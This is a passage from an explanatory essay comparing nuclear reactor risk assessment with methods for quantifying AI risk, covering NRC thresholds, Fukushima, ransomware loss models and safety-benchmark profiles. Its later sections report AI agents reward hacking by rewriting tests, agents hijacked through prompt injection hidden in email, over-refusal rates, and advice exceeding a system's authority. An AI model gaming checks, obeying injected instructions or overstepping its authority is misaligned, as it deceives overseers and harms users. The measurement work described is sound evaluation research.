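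- It is consistent with defence in depth, which means having several independent layers of protection and never relying on just one.
- It keeps sufficient safety margins, so that equipment can withstand more than engineers expect it to face.
- Any increase in risk is small and consistent with the 1986 goals.
- The operator monitors the effects afterwards.

Only the fourth principle depends directly on the calculated frequencies, for which the guide has the following thresholds per reactor-year.

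| Increase in CDF | Increase in LERF | What the NRC does |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10⁻⁶ | Below 10⁻⁷ | Considers the change, normally without asking for the plant's total |
| 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | Considers it only if the total CDF is below 10⁻⁴ and the total LERF below 10⁻⁵ |
| Above 10⁻⁵ | Above 10⁻⁶ | Does not normally consider it |

The NRC would consider a change that added 3 × 10⁻⁶ to a plant's CDF of 4 × 10⁻⁵, provided the LERF figures also qualified. It could still refuse if the change removed one of only two barriers against an accident. The guide calls the lines between the regions "intentionally blurry", and the staff examine an application more closely as its results approach a line.

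The shared power supply example shows why the NRC does not rely on the frequencies alone. An analyst who overlooked the sharing would report a CDF of 10⁻⁵ from pipe breaks, a tenth of the guideline, while one who noticed it would report 1.1 × 10⁻⁴, which exceeds the guideline. Defence in depth offers some protection against such mistakes because it leads engineers to look for separate power supplies whatever the calculated frequency.

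NRC staff note that the agency could, in theory, let operators drop any measure that adequate protection does not require if it does little to reduce risk or costs more than it is worth. They chose a stricter policy because the calculations are uncertain and new safety problems keep emerging, even in a mature industry.

CDF is probably more trustworthy for comparing a plant before and after a change than for comparing two plants. Some of an analyst's mistakes affect the before and after figures equally, so they cancel out in the difference. They may not cancel when different analysts have studied different plants. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2019), a group critical of the nuclear industry, compared the Wolf Creek plant in Kansas with Callaway in Missouri, which has the same standardised Westinghouse design. According to the plants' own studies, some events were 10 to 20 times more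 likely to lead to core damage at Callaway. At Indian Point in New York, one reactor had a reported accident risk more than 25% higher than that of the reactor beside it, which had the same design.

These comparisons are old. The two Indian Point reactors had different owners at the time, and both have since closed. Plants of the same design can also differ in their procedures, repairs and local hazards. Those differences might easily explain a 25% gap. It is much harder to believe that they explain a factor of 20 for the same event, which seems more likely to come from differences in the analysts' assumptions. A ranking of the plants by these figures might therefore have mostly reflected differences between the studies.

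### How the predictions compare with the record

Core-damage accidents have been more frequent than the usual estimates imply. A 2003 study for the European Commission described 5 × 10⁻⁵ per reactor-year as a common result for core damage frequency (CDF). In 2008 the Electric Power Research Institute estimated 2 × 10⁻⁵ for American plants. With 500 reactors in the world, the first rate would mean one core-damage accident every 40 years, and the second would mean one every 100 years.

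In April 2011, weeks after the Fukushima accident, Thomas Cochran of the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, published a count of actual accidents. By his count, 11 commercial power reactors had suffered serious core damage in about 14,400 reactor-years, which is one per 1,309 reactor-years, or 7.6 × 10⁻⁴ per reactor-year. At the rate in the 2003 study, the expected number would have been 0.72.

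The size of this gap depends on which cases one counts. In five of the 11 cases, the damage was light enough for the operators to repair the reactor and restart it. Excluding those five cases gives a rate of one in 2,400 reactor-years. Three of the remaining six were at Fukushima and had the same cause, and counting them as a single accident lowers the rate to one in 3,600. This is still more than five times the 2003 estimate. If accidents occurred independently at the estimated rate, the chance of four or more in 14,400 reactor-years would be less than 1%.

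Defenders of the estimates can fairly reply that the accident record is a poor guide to the plants the estimates describe. The record includes Chernobyl, a Soviet design very different from American reactors, and early plants that nobody would build now. Operators have also corrected many of the weaknesses that past accidents exposed. These differences may account for much of the remaining gap. But this argument also makes the estimates very hard to refute, because after each accident engineers can say that they have fixed the problem and the old record no longer applies.

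Fukushima is a more awkward case because its reactors were General Electric designs that are common in the United States. In 1995 Sandia National Laboratories estimated the CDF of individual American reactors of these types at between 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻⁷. Fukushima's original design allowed for a tsunami of 3.1 metres, but the one that hit the plant was more than 15 metres high. Emergency cooling failed, and three of the six reactors suffered core damage.

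Critics take this as proof that a PRA can be precise and still miss the risks that matter most. Knowing the failure rate of every pump is little use if the tree has no branch for a wave that floods them all. WASH-1400 considered tsunamis but assessed the risk as negligible, because designers had to build coastal plants to withstand the largest expected waves. This assumed that the designers would predict those waves correctly. At Fukushima they did not, and in 2008 the plant's managers put off measures that might have protected it.

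Engineers answer that the fault lay in what people chose to analyse, not in the method. A tsunami, like the shared power supply, is a source of common-cause failure, and an analyst can add it to the tree as another initiating event. The NRC's guide already lists external flooding among the usual hazards, although it lets operators skip the full calculation for a hazard if they can show that it would not affect the decision.

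This answer supports using the method but not quoting its result alone. A reader can't tell from a CDF of 10⁻⁵ whether the analyst included tsunamis, so they also need to know what the calculation covers. Even then, they have to trust that the analyst thought of every hazard.

Fukushima also exposed a problem with counting accidents reactor by reactor. At a hypothetical site with six reactors, each with a CDF of 10⁻⁵ a year, the chance that two or more suffer core damage in the same year is about 1.5 × 10⁻⁹ if their accidents are independent. If a tenth of each reactor's CDF instead comes from floods that would damage all six, that chance rises to about 10⁻⁶, more than 600 times as high.

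Each reactor's CDF is unchanged. The frequency of accidents at the site has fallen slightly, from 6 × 10⁻⁵ to 5.5 × 10⁻⁵ a year, because several reactors now sometimes fail in one accident instead of in separate ones. But six damaged reactors release more radioactive material than one does, and their operators have to respond to all six at once, sharing the same staff and roads. An analyst has to model the whole site to see this.

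### What Part 53 requires

The NRC's newest licensing rule, Part 53, requires a risk calculation but does not specify which number to calculate. The rule took effect on 29 April 2026, and developers may choose whether to use it (*NRC finalizes new licensing framework for advanced reactors*, by the law firm Hogan Lovells, 2026). The NRC wanted a rule that would suit any type of reactor. Its older rules assumed cooling by ordinary water, so developers of other designs had to ask for exemptions (*NRC unveils Part 53 final rule*, Nuclear News, 2026).

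*Risk-Informed, Technology-Inclusive Regulatory Framework for Commercial Nuclear Plants* (2026), published in the eCFR, the government's online code of regulations, combines several tests. For certain accidents that designers must assume will happen, the developer has to show that a person at the edge of the site's exclusion area would receive no more than 25 rem of radiation in any two hours. The same limit applies further out, at the boundary of the low-population zone, for the whole time the radioactive cloud takes to pass. A developer cannot pass this test by arguing that the accident is improbable.

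For other accidents, from the fairly common to the very rare, the developer must calculate "comprehensive risk metrics" and meet objectives that the NRC finds acceptable. The developer must also provide defence in depth to make up for uncertainty in the analysis, and may not rely on a single piece of equipment, human action or procedure, however robust. The NRC treats deliberate attack separately and does not require developers to add features specifically to protect the plant against attack or sabotage by an enemy of the United States.

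Developers may propose their own metrics. They can use the 1986 health goals, or core damage frequency and large early release frequency where those make sense, which they don't for every reactor. In a molten salt reactor, for example, the fuel may already be liquid, and NRC staff acknowledge that it may be impossible to define "core damage" usefully. After public comments, the staff also changed the rule to allow systematic ways of evaluating risk other than probabilistic risk assessment.

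Some commenters objected to this flexibility. One wanted the NRC to specify a set of numbers. Another said that the existing metrics had taken years of research and negotiation, and thought it unrealistic to expect a company to invent a new one and get it approved in a single application. A third feared that such a vague requirement would make it harder to ensure that new reactors are as safe as old ones. The NRC replied that developers can use the existing goals, and promised further guidance.

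The second commenter also argued that a comprehensive figure should be enough to show that a plant is "safe enough". The NRC rejected this, saying that no single requirement is enough to show that. Before the rule was final, Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Comprehensive Risk Metrics for Nuclear Reactor Regulation* (2024) had likewise concluded that a comprehensive metric can contribute to a finding that the public has adequate protection, but only in combination with other safety limits and licensing requirements.

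Another commenter complained that the rule did not address whether one reactor is safer than another. NRC staff answered that they judge each application against the requirements and, under long-standing policy, do not establish a reactor's safety by comparing it with others.

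## The case for estimating AI risk as probability and severity

A benchmark failure rate can be used to estimate harm only when it is combined with exposure and severity. Those who want AI safety figures to resemble the accident frequencies that reactor engineers estimate argue that a figure combining all three would measure something outside the test, such as harmful answers a month or dollars of damage a year.

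Few benchmarks estimate both the probability and the severity of harm. Most report only pass or fail rates, and just 36 of the 210 that Yu and colleagues reviewed distinguish levels of severity. Only 14 of those give a principled reason for their levels, such as earlier research or an industry standard. The other 22 rely on the designers' own judgment or on labels from a language model, or give no reason. If nobody has justified a scale from 1 to 5, a reader can't know whether a 4 is twice as bad as a 2 or a thousand times as bad, so an average of such scores has no clear meaning.

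### Weighting failures by how often people ask

Yu and colleagues suggest multiplying a system's failure rate in each hazard category by the category's prevalence, which is the share of real requests that fall into it:

(1 − refusal rate) × prevalence.

The refusal rates come from a benchmark called AIR 2024, and the prevalences come from WildChat, a collection of about a million real exchanges with a chatbot. The table applies the formula to Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from March 2024, only as an illustration.

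| Category | Refusal rate | Prevalence | Requests answered, per million of all requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 0.05% | 11 |
| Hate and toxicity | 95.1% | 0.14% | 69 |
| Violence and extremism | 84.8% | 0.79% | 1,201 |
| Sexual content | 80.6% | 5.93% | 11,504 |

The refusal rates for violence and sexual content are only about four points apart, but the model would answer nearly ten times as many sexual requests. (These rates come from the paper's appendix, where all four results follow from the formula. A shorter table in the paper appears to swap figures between the rows for violence and sexual content. With the refusal rates printed there, the formula gives about 1,500 and 9,000 per million, which are not the results shown.)

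The weighting preserves the ranking of models within a category, because the same prevalence multiplies every model's failure rate. It can change their ranking on the total, although Yu and colleagues say that it preserves the ranking. On a plain average of the four categories, Claude 3 Opus refused 85% of harmful requests and the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 refused 83%. After weighting, Opus would answer about 20,000 harmful requests per million and Llama 13,700, because Llama refused more of the sexual requests.

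The weighted figure assumes that WildChat's users resemble the system's own users, which Yu and colleagues admit is doubtful, and that real requests are about as hard to refuse as the benchmark's. It also still treats every failure as equally harmful. For Claude 3 Haiku, an answer about self-harm would have to be about a thousand times as harmful as a sexual one for the two categories to contribute equally to the expected harm.

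Severity is harder to estimate than prevalence. To estimate yearly copyright losses, Yu and colleagues use $31,591 per case, the average of 202 American court awards on a logarithmic scale. They deliberately chose a typical award, but an expected loss requires the ordinary average, which a few enormous awards pull upwards. If the awards follow a bell curve on the logarithmic scale, with the spread that the paper reports, their ordinary average is about $400,000. The platform's expected loss is then nearly $180,000 a year, compared with about $14,000 from multiplying the paper's own factors before rounding.

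Even a good estimate of total harm can mislead someone choosing a product. Yu and colleagues estimate the potential harm from poor answers to American teenagers who mention suicide attempts. With help from experts, they convert four clinical levels of urgency into weights of 0, 0.1, 0.4 and 1. They conclude that the total potential harm from GPT-5.6 Sol is about 14 times that from Claude Sonnet 5. Both models fell below the standard for a good answer in 12.5% of cases, but the total is higher for GPT-5.6 Sol because they assign ChatGPT 59% of the market and Claude 3%. Per conversation, the paper's figures imply about 50% more potential harm from Claude. A health official deciding which company to press first needs the total, but a parent choosing a chatbot needs the figure per conversation.

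### A ransomware model from start to finish

The non-profit SaferAI has built a much fuller model of how AI might increase cybercrime. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) describes nine scenarios, each combining a type of attacker, a type of victim and a method. In the scenario documented in most detail, gangs of about ten people attack companies with 75 to 250 employees. They break in through a flaw in internet-facing software, steal the company's data, encrypt its files and demand a ransom.

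The model has four factors: the number of gangs, the attacks each gang attempts in a year, the probability that an attack succeeds, and the damage if it does. Murray and colleagues first estimate these for a world in which AI gives criminals no real help.

To count the gangs, Murray and colleagues assume that about 700 criminal groups and individuals rent ransomware from its makers. They narrow these to the groups that are large enough, attack companies of the right size, both steal and encrypt data, and use software flaws to get in. That leaves about ten, with a plausible range of 1 to 40. They estimate each gang's attempts in three rough ways, which give 150, 350 and 400 a year, and settle on 200.

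An attack succeeds only if the gang completes every necessary step. The gang has to break in (60%), run its own code (50%), gain an administrator's powers (70%), map the network (85%), spread to other machines (65%), collect the data (90%), stay in contact with its software (90%), send the data out (85%) and encrypt the files (80%). Each figure is the probability of success given success so far, so the probability of the whole attack is

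0.60 × 0.50 × 0.70 × 0.85 × 0.65 × 0.90 × 0.90 × 0.85 × 0.80 ≈ 0.064.

A successful attack costs the victim about $650,000 in recovery and $165,000 in ransom, since roughly 30% of victims pay and the average payment is $550,000. The expected loss, with the damage rounded to $0.8 million, is therefore

10 × 200 × 0.064 × $0.8 million ≈ $102 million a year.

Murray and colleagues could check part of their estimate against reported ransom payments. If every ransomware criminal earned as much as the members of these gangs, victims would pay about $600 million a year in ransoms. The analysis firm Chainalysis put the actual total for 2024 at $813 million. The agreement is encouraging, but errors in several factors could cancel out and still give a plausible total.

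### What the experts thought AI would add

No comparable data show how much AI helps the gangs, so Murray and colleagues asked cybersecurity specialists to estimate it, a method called expert elicitation. They approached 43 specialists, and nine took part. The specialists considered tasks from two benchmarks: Cybench, a set of 40 hacking exercises, and BountyBench, which uses 40 real software flaws. For each task, they estimated what a factor such as the number of gangs would be if criminals had an AI that could do the task. They gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay between those two. Then they discussed their reasons and estimated again.

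One scenario required 50 such sets of estimates from each specialist. For the other eight scenarios, Murray and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.5, instructed to answer as five different cybersecurity experts. They also used these simulated experts on the ransomware scenario for comparison.

The final step is a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer draws a value for each factor from an expert's range, multiplies the values and repeats this many thousands of times. With AI as capable as the best systems of October 2025, the simulated experts' estimates give a most likely loss of $103 million a year. The 5th percentile is $8.8 million and the 95th is $1.75 billion, about 200 times as much.

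Some of this uncertainty matters less to someone who only wants to know how much AI increases losses. If the true number of gangs is 30 rather than 10, the losses with and without AI both triple and their ratio is unchanged. Reactor engineers benefit in the same way when they compare a plant's risk before and after a change. Murray and colleagues therefore think their results can help set priorities, but recommend against using the exact numbers for decisions.

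The ratio is also uncertain. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of gangs, were up to 70% lower. Across the whole ransomware model, the human experts expected AI to increase the damage far more than the simulated experts did, in places by over ten times as much.

In two of the nine scenarios, AI even appears to reduce the expected damage. The simulated experts did argue that current tools could mislead skilled attackers and slow them down. But Murray and colleagues also trace the result to the shape of the ranges, because the simulated experts tended to give narrower and more symmetrical ones than those in the model without AI. For quantities, the simulation uses a distribution whose mean is

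(*a* + 4*m* + *b*) / 6,

where *a* is the lowest possible value, *m* the most likely and *b* the highest. Suppose that the range for the number of gangs is 1 to 40 without AI and 5 to 15 with it, and that the most likely value is 10 in both cases (the second range is invented). The mean falls from 13.5 to 10, and the expected loss falls by a quarter, although nobody has changed their best guess.

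The dollar figure is not an estimate for any particular AI system either. Murray and colleagues base the current level of ability on Claude Sonnet 4.5's results on one benchmark and an OpenAI system's results on the other, and they assume that criminals have unrestricted access to the AI's abilities. An estimate for one chatbot would also have to account for the probability that criminals get past its safeguards and for what they could do with other available systems.

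### Bands and thresholds

When estimates are this uncertain, an analyst can report an order of magnitude rather than a precise number. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto et al., 2025) takes this approach in its version of the reactor engineers' method. An assessor looks for hazards by examining different aspects of a system, such as its abilities, its knowledge and what its surroundings allow it to do. The assessor then traces the pathways from each hazard to harm, and records the reasoning and the uncertainty in a workbook. The assessor rates each pathway by placing its likelihood in one of several broad bands and combining this with a level of severity, from marginal to globally catastrophic.

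Their formula for the likelihood of a harmful scenario is

P(capability exists) × P(misuse, if it exists) × P(harm, if misused).

Suppose a system certainly has a dangerous ability, the chance of someone misusing it in a given year is 1%, and misuse leads to a disaster once in a thousand cases. The estimated chance of disaster is then 1 in 100,000 a year. If the last two estimates could each be ten times too high or too low, the true figure could be anywhere from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10 million. Reporting risk in broad bands makes it harder to mistake such a figure for a measurement. But SaferAI's range for ransomware losses would span several bands even if each covered a factor of ten.

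Listing hazards this systematically also produces a great many scenarios. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) call choosing among them potentially overwhelming in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, a companion paper to the cybercrime study. They prefer to select a few representative scenarios and estimate every step in each. This makes the individual estimates easier to criticise but leaves more of the total risk out of the calculation.

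Proponents see these estimates as useful mainly for setting risk thresholds, which are limits on the probability or amount of harm. AI companies mostly use capability thresholds instead, deciding in advance which safeguards they will add if a model can do a certain dangerous thing. Murray and colleagues object that such a rule does not establish how much risk there was or how much of it the safeguards remove. Their example of a risk threshold comes from aviation, where American regulators require that failures which would prevent a safe flight and landing happen less than once in a billion flight hours. They also cite 2024 work by Koessler and colleagues on risk thresholds for AI.

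A regulator who sets a threshold for AI would have to specify how confident she wants to be that the risk is below it. Suppose she will tolerate an expected loss of up to $1 billion a year from this kind of ransomware. SaferAI's estimate for the AI of October 2025 puts the most likely loss at $103 million, well within the limit. But the estimate's 95th percentile is $1.75 billion, so the AI would fail if she wanted to be 95% confident that the expected loss was below the limit. A developer and a regulator could therefore accept the same estimate and the same limit and still disagree about whether the AI was safe enough.

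### How far the comparison with reactors holds

Reactor analysts can count how often pumps fail to start, but nobody has a similar record of criminals' failed attacks, because gangs publicise only their successes and many victims keep quiet. One source that Murray and colleagues consulted counted 493 million ransomware attempts in 2022, which would mean about 160,000 for each of the 3,000 criminals they assume. Their own figure works out at 20 each. The source probably counted every email or scan as an attempt, while Murray and colleagues count only attempts to exploit a flaw. Someone who used the wrong figure could be out by a factor of thousands.

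For the worst harms, there may be no events to count. Murray and colleagues note that the lack of biological attacks in recent years sets an upper limit on their frequency, but the limit is loose. If a type of attack has not happened in 30 years, its yearly probability could still be almost 10%, since at that rate 30 years without an attack would occur by chance about one time in twenty. Years without an attack before criminals had capable AI are also weak evidence about the years after. The part of the calculation that concerns AI has the least data, because no records connect a benchmark score with the harm that criminals do.

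Reactor analysts also rarely have to model an opponent. Unlike a flood, an attacker who meets a good defence tries another way in. Suppose a gang's best method works 10% of the time and its second best 8%. If a new safeguard cuts the success rate of the best method to 1%, an analyst who assumed the gang's behaviour was fixed would expect a tenfold fall in successful attacks. But the gang would switch to the second method, and successful attacks would fall by only a fifth. Defenders adapt too, and SaferAI's models leave out their response to AI. The NRC's practice is a reason for caution, because the agency treats deliberate attack separately from the accidents in its risk calculations.

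An incomplete list of scenarios weakens both kinds of estimate, as the tsunami at Fukushima showed for reactors. The problem is worse for AI if it makes new kinds of attack possible. SaferAI mostly measures AI's contribution to risk as a change from the world without AI. Murray and colleagues give the example of amateurs attacking uranium plants. If amateurs never do this today, the starting figure is zero, and multiplying it by any improvement still gives zero. They concede that wholly new threats would need a different approach.

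AI systems also change much faster than reactors. In an earlier study, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), experts thought that the models of the time might raise the likelihood of a successful malware attack by 5 to 10%. By October 2025, SaferAI was using stronger models as its reference, and by 2026 Yu and colleagues were testing their successors. SaferAI partly addresses this problem by tying its estimates to benchmark tasks. When a new model solves a harder task, an analyst can look up the estimate for that task without consulting the experts again. This works only until models solve the hardest task on the list, and only while attackers and defences otherwise stay much the same.

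Frequent updates can solve much of the last problem, but they cannot make up for the lack of data or stop attackers from adapting. An AI risk estimate today is therefore closer to a structured summary of expert opinion than to a nuclear reactor's core damage frequency, though that figure also involves a good deal of judgment.

### Are unstated estimates worse?

Proponents, like defenders of a comparable score, reply that people will judge the risk anyway and should do so openly. If a company and a regulator both accept a model's risk without writing down a probability, nobody can see whether they disagree about the number of attackers, the strength of the safeguards or the amount of damage.

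Numerical risk estimates are easier to correct than verbal ones. SaferAI's ransomware model assumes that 40% of gangs both steal and encrypt data. A reader who thinks the figure is 80% can double the number of gangs and see the expected loss double. Nobody can make that kind of correction to a statement that AI "significantly" increases the risk of ransomware. Numbers are also easier to prove wrong. Murray and colleagues point out that if a model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and no rise appears, its makers know they have to revise it.

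The reply is a good argument for making estimates and publishing the assumptions behind them, but a weaker one for publishing a single result. A reader who sees only "$103 million a year" can't correct the count of gangs and won't know that the range reaches $1.75 billion. A precise figure may also persuade people who would have questioned a vague one. Murray and colleagues avoid these problems by publishing the steps and ranges with the result. An official choosing a chatbot could use their work to decide which safeguards to ask about, but it would not give her a risk figure for any of the chatbots.

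## The case for a profile of separate measures

Someone choosing between chatbots does not need an estimate of total harm if she knows how often each one fails on the hazards that concern her. Supporters of a safety profile argue that averaging these failure rates hides where a system is weak and weights the hazards by the publisher's priorities instead of the buyer's.

Companies that use AI agents have different safety priorities. A company that lets an agent read incoming email needs to know how easily strangers can hijack it with instructions hidden in a message. A company that leaves an agent to repair software overnight needs to know whether it will cheat, for instance by rewriting a test it can't pass. An average of the two results would be of little use to either company.

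### The Frontier Hazard Tracker

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which opened in December 2026, has 17 benchmarks and a report on each of 78 models. It covers nine risk areas. Gray Swan classes four as catastrophic (chemical weapons, biological weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control) and five as general (security, data protection, harmful content, human-AI interaction and bias). The home page lists results for each test and gives no overall score.

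The table shows three models from November 2026. The two misuse columns give the chance that one attempt breaks the model's safeguards. The last column gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated (reward hacking), averaged over 25 scenarios.

| Model | Chemical misuse | Biological misuse | Reward hacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% | 1.1% |
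| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% | 8.0% |

These models rank in the same order on all three tests, so any composite of the tests would preserve that order. But a single score would not show how much the gaps between models vary from test to test. Neon's safeguards against biological misuse broke about twice as often as Astra's, while Neon cheated ten times as often as Astra.

The ranking changes when other hazards are measured. According to iAfrica, Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon did best against prompt injection, an attack that uses hidden instructions. Attackers compromised them 2.3% and 2.5% of the time, respectively, within 15 attacks. But models from OpenAI and Anthropic took the top seven places for reward hacking, so no Google model ranked above eighth. A buyer's shortlist would therefore depend on whether hostile email or cheating by the model was the greater concern.

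Models from the same company also differ a great deal. Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen cheated in 18.6% of runs and its Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%, compared with 8.0% for Neon. Google's general reputation or a company-wide grade would hide these differences.

Some of the tracker's rows are not comparable. Attackers had one attempt in the test behind Astra's 1.4% for chemical misuse, but fifteen in the test behind Argon's 2.3% for prompt injection. Models have also taken different numbers of tests. Gray Swan lists 16 results for Astra, nine for Sol and eight each for Neon and Hydrogen.

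Gray Swan developed 12 of the benchmarks with Nvidia, which makes some of the models on the tracker. Gray Swan says it pays for its public evaluations itself and controls the findings. The results show little sign of favouritism, since Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL did worst on prompt injection, at 94.3%.

### A profile with two rows

A useful profile can have as few as two scores. In FORTRESS, Knight and colleagues report risk and over-refusal separately, so a buyer can tell a system that is mediocre on both from one that is excellent on one and terrible on the other, even if their averages are equal.

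Even these two scores are averages. The risk score, for instance, is the average percentage of checklist items that the answers contain, where each checklist has four to seven harmful items. If every checklist had five items, a system that gave away one item in every answer would score 20, and so would a system that refused four requests in five and answered the fifth completely. The second system would probably be much more useful to a terrorist. A profile prevents results on one hazard from offsetting results on another, but it does not prevent answers from offsetting each other within a single score.

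The leaderboard also has to order the systems, and it sorts them by risk. Claude 3.5 Sonnet therefore comes first in the table of paired scores, even though it has the highest over-refusal score there. A reader who looks only at the top of the list gives no weight to over-refusal.

### Eligibility before ranking

Engineers can prevent an option's strengths from excusing a dangerous fault by discarding every option that fails an essential requirement before they rank the rest. Misra, Vyas and colleagues (2026), in *ADMITBench*, apply this rule to the advice language models give operators of industrial plants. They judge the proposed action separately from the diagnosis, because a model may correctly diagnose a loss of cooling and then recommend an action that exceeds the authority the plant has given the AI system.

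An action must pass five gates:

- The record of the proposed action is complete and valid.
- The evidence is available, current and consistent with the state of the plant.
- The advice shows enough understanding of the hazard to justify the action, or hands the decision to someone else.
- The action follows plant procedures and stays within the system's authority.
- A simulation or a set of rules predicts acceptable physical consequences.

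Only an action that passes all five gets a score. With *E* for the quality of the evidence, *H* for understanding of the hazard, *A* for admissibility, *P* for physical consequences and *U* for usefulness, each between 0 and 1, the score is

0.15*E* + 0.15*H* + 0.20*A* + 0.30*P* + 0.20*U*.

In this example with invented numbers, one recommendation is perfect except that it exceeds the system's authority, so *A* is 0 and everything else is 1. The formula alone would give it 0.80. A second recommendation is to call the supervisor, with *E* at 0.8, *H* at 0.6, *A* at 0.9, *P* at 0.8 and *U* at 0.4, which gives 0.71. The formula alone would rank the forbidden action higher, but the gates exclude it from scoring, so the call to the supervisor is the only eligible action left.

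Misra and colleagues give a failed action no score because a zero would still put it on the same scale as the eligible ones. But to a reader who sees only the scores, a system whose advice is ineligible half the time can look as good as one whose advice is always eligible, since the average covers only eligible advice. Misra and colleagues therefore want evaluators to publish how often a system fails each gate. They regard these failure rates as the main report and the score as secondary, partly because two systems can have equal scores and different weaknesses.

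The scoring also counts "verify", "hold" and "escalate" as proper actions when the evidence is poor, so a system does not lose marks for justified caution. But the first release contains only two plants, both modelled by the same team, and reports no results for any language model. It offers an argument for this way of scoring but no evidence yet of how well it works.

A pass-or-fail gate suits a single action, which either breaks a rule or doesn't. A chatbot that gives millions of answers will occasionally break almost any rule, so the equivalent for a whole system is a floor, a minimum result on one hazard that results elsewhere can't offset. If the hazard is measured by a failure rate, this means setting a maximum rate.

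### Thresholds for each domain

AI developers already assess the most serious hazards separately. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety report for two models released in November, has separate assessments of biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI assigns levels such as High and Critical in each domain. In the April 2025 version of its framework, High meant that a model could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and Critical meant that it could open unprecedented ones.

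The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's conclusions that both models reach Critical for cybersecurity and High for biology and chemistry, but only Astra reaches High for self-improvement. If OpenAI had published only each model's worst level, both would be listed as Critical and readers would not see the difference in self-improvement.

A single label for a whole domain can still hide disagreement between evaluations. By thezvi's reading, OpenAI's biological tests showed very little progress since the previous Astra. The outside evaluator Sequitur Research found large improvements, and another, SecureBio, found some gains and some losses. The label also cannot rise past its top level, Critical. GPT-6 Astra already had that rating for cybersecurity, so the label cannot show whether its successor is more dangerous.

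These levels are based on capability thresholds and do not measure how well a model's safeguards prevent misuse, so a buyer needs a separate measure of safeguards as well. GPT-6.2 Astra is rated High for biology, yet in Gray Swan's test a single attempt to get help with biological weapons broke its safeguards only 2.9% of the time.

Anthropic's policy of May 2025 likewise had one set of thresholds for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and another for the automation of AI research. That month the company put stricter protections on Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model had crossed a threshold in one of these domains, weapons.

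The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary route to complying with the EU's AI Act, also treats risks separately. According to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025), signatories must set clear and measurable thresholds of acceptable risk for each systemic risk they identify, and explain how these guide their decisions. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, notes that xAI and Magic heavily emphasise quantitative benchmarks, unlike most other developers.

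A developer must still reach one overall verdict, because it either releases a model or doesn't. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review that a model must pass before it moves from research to internal use, and again before public release. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra when it needed more time to meet the company's standards. Separate assessments inform such a decision, but outsiders can check the decision only if the company publishes both the assessments and the standard for each.

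### Designing the report

The designer of a profile starts by listing hazards, and should list two separately if a reader might act differently on each. Gray Swan separates chemical from biological weapons, although the two results differ by at most 1.5 percentage points for each of the three models in the table. A regulator may want both rows, but a tax office could probably combine them. Extra rows can make a profile unwieldy, since 17 tests of 78 models would fill 1,326 cells.

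Different hazards need different measures. Attack success rate suits hazards that involve a deliberate attacker, while cheating is better measured by the share of ordinary runs in which it occurs. A safety report should give the rate itself as well as any comparison. OpenAI reports that in a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. A buyer would also want to know whether the rate fell from 2% to 1% or from 0.002% to 0.001%.

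Each result needs **an interval** that shows how far chance might have moved it. Suppose an agent cheats in 8 of 1,000 runs, or 0.8%. If the runs are independent, a standard 95% interval is about 0.4% to 1.6%. But if the runs are 40 attempts at each of 25 scenarios, and all eight cases of cheating come from one scenario, then the agent cheated in a fifth of its attempts at that scenario and never in the others. The overall rate then depends on how common that kind of situation is, and treating the scenario as the unit of analysis widens the interval to roughly 0.1% to 4%.

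Knight and colleagues use their margins of error to avoid false distinctions between systems. On the FORTRESS leaderboard, eight systems with risk scores from 14.79 to 17.04 share eighth place.

**Attack effort.** A success rate means little unless the reader knows who attacked, with what tools and how many times. In a contest that Gray Swan ran in November 2026, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts to break AI models. About one attempt in 36 succeeded, while about one person in four succeeded at least once, so the success rate depends on whether it counts attempts or people.

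The report must state which version of the system the testers used and with what settings. In August 2026 OpenAI explained that it runs safety tests at the lowest reasoning settings, which account for most use, and capability tests at the highest. Each choice suits its purpose, but the two sets of results then describe different configurations in the same document. Some of OpenAI's published cybersecurity results for GPT-6 Astra come from a version with special access, as the company states beside them, rather than the version ordinary customers get.

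The configuration can depend on the user. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra so that the company can make it refuse more requests from users flagged as potentially high-risk. A tester with a flagged account might measure a more cautious system than a new customer would use. The report also needs a date and a list of corrections, such as the change log in the GPT-6.2 card.

Somebody must set a floor for each hazard by deciding how much failure is too much. This is as much a value judgment as choosing a weight in a composite index, and the profile does not remove the need for it. As with AILuminate's grades, a trivial difference can also decide whether a system passes.

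A floor can stay fixed or move with the market. The *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, warns that a fixed floor could hold back a careful company while others go ahead with weaker safeguards. A moving floor may lead to "risk creep". For example, if a rule lets each new system fail up to 20% more often than the last one on the market, a 2% failure rate can double in four releases without anyone breaking the rule.

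Setting many minimum scores makes an assessment stricter than it looks. If an acceptable system has a 5% chance of missing each of 20 minimums through bad luck, and the misses are independent, it has a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of missing at least one. Designers should therefore set minimums only for the few hazards serious enough to rule a system out.

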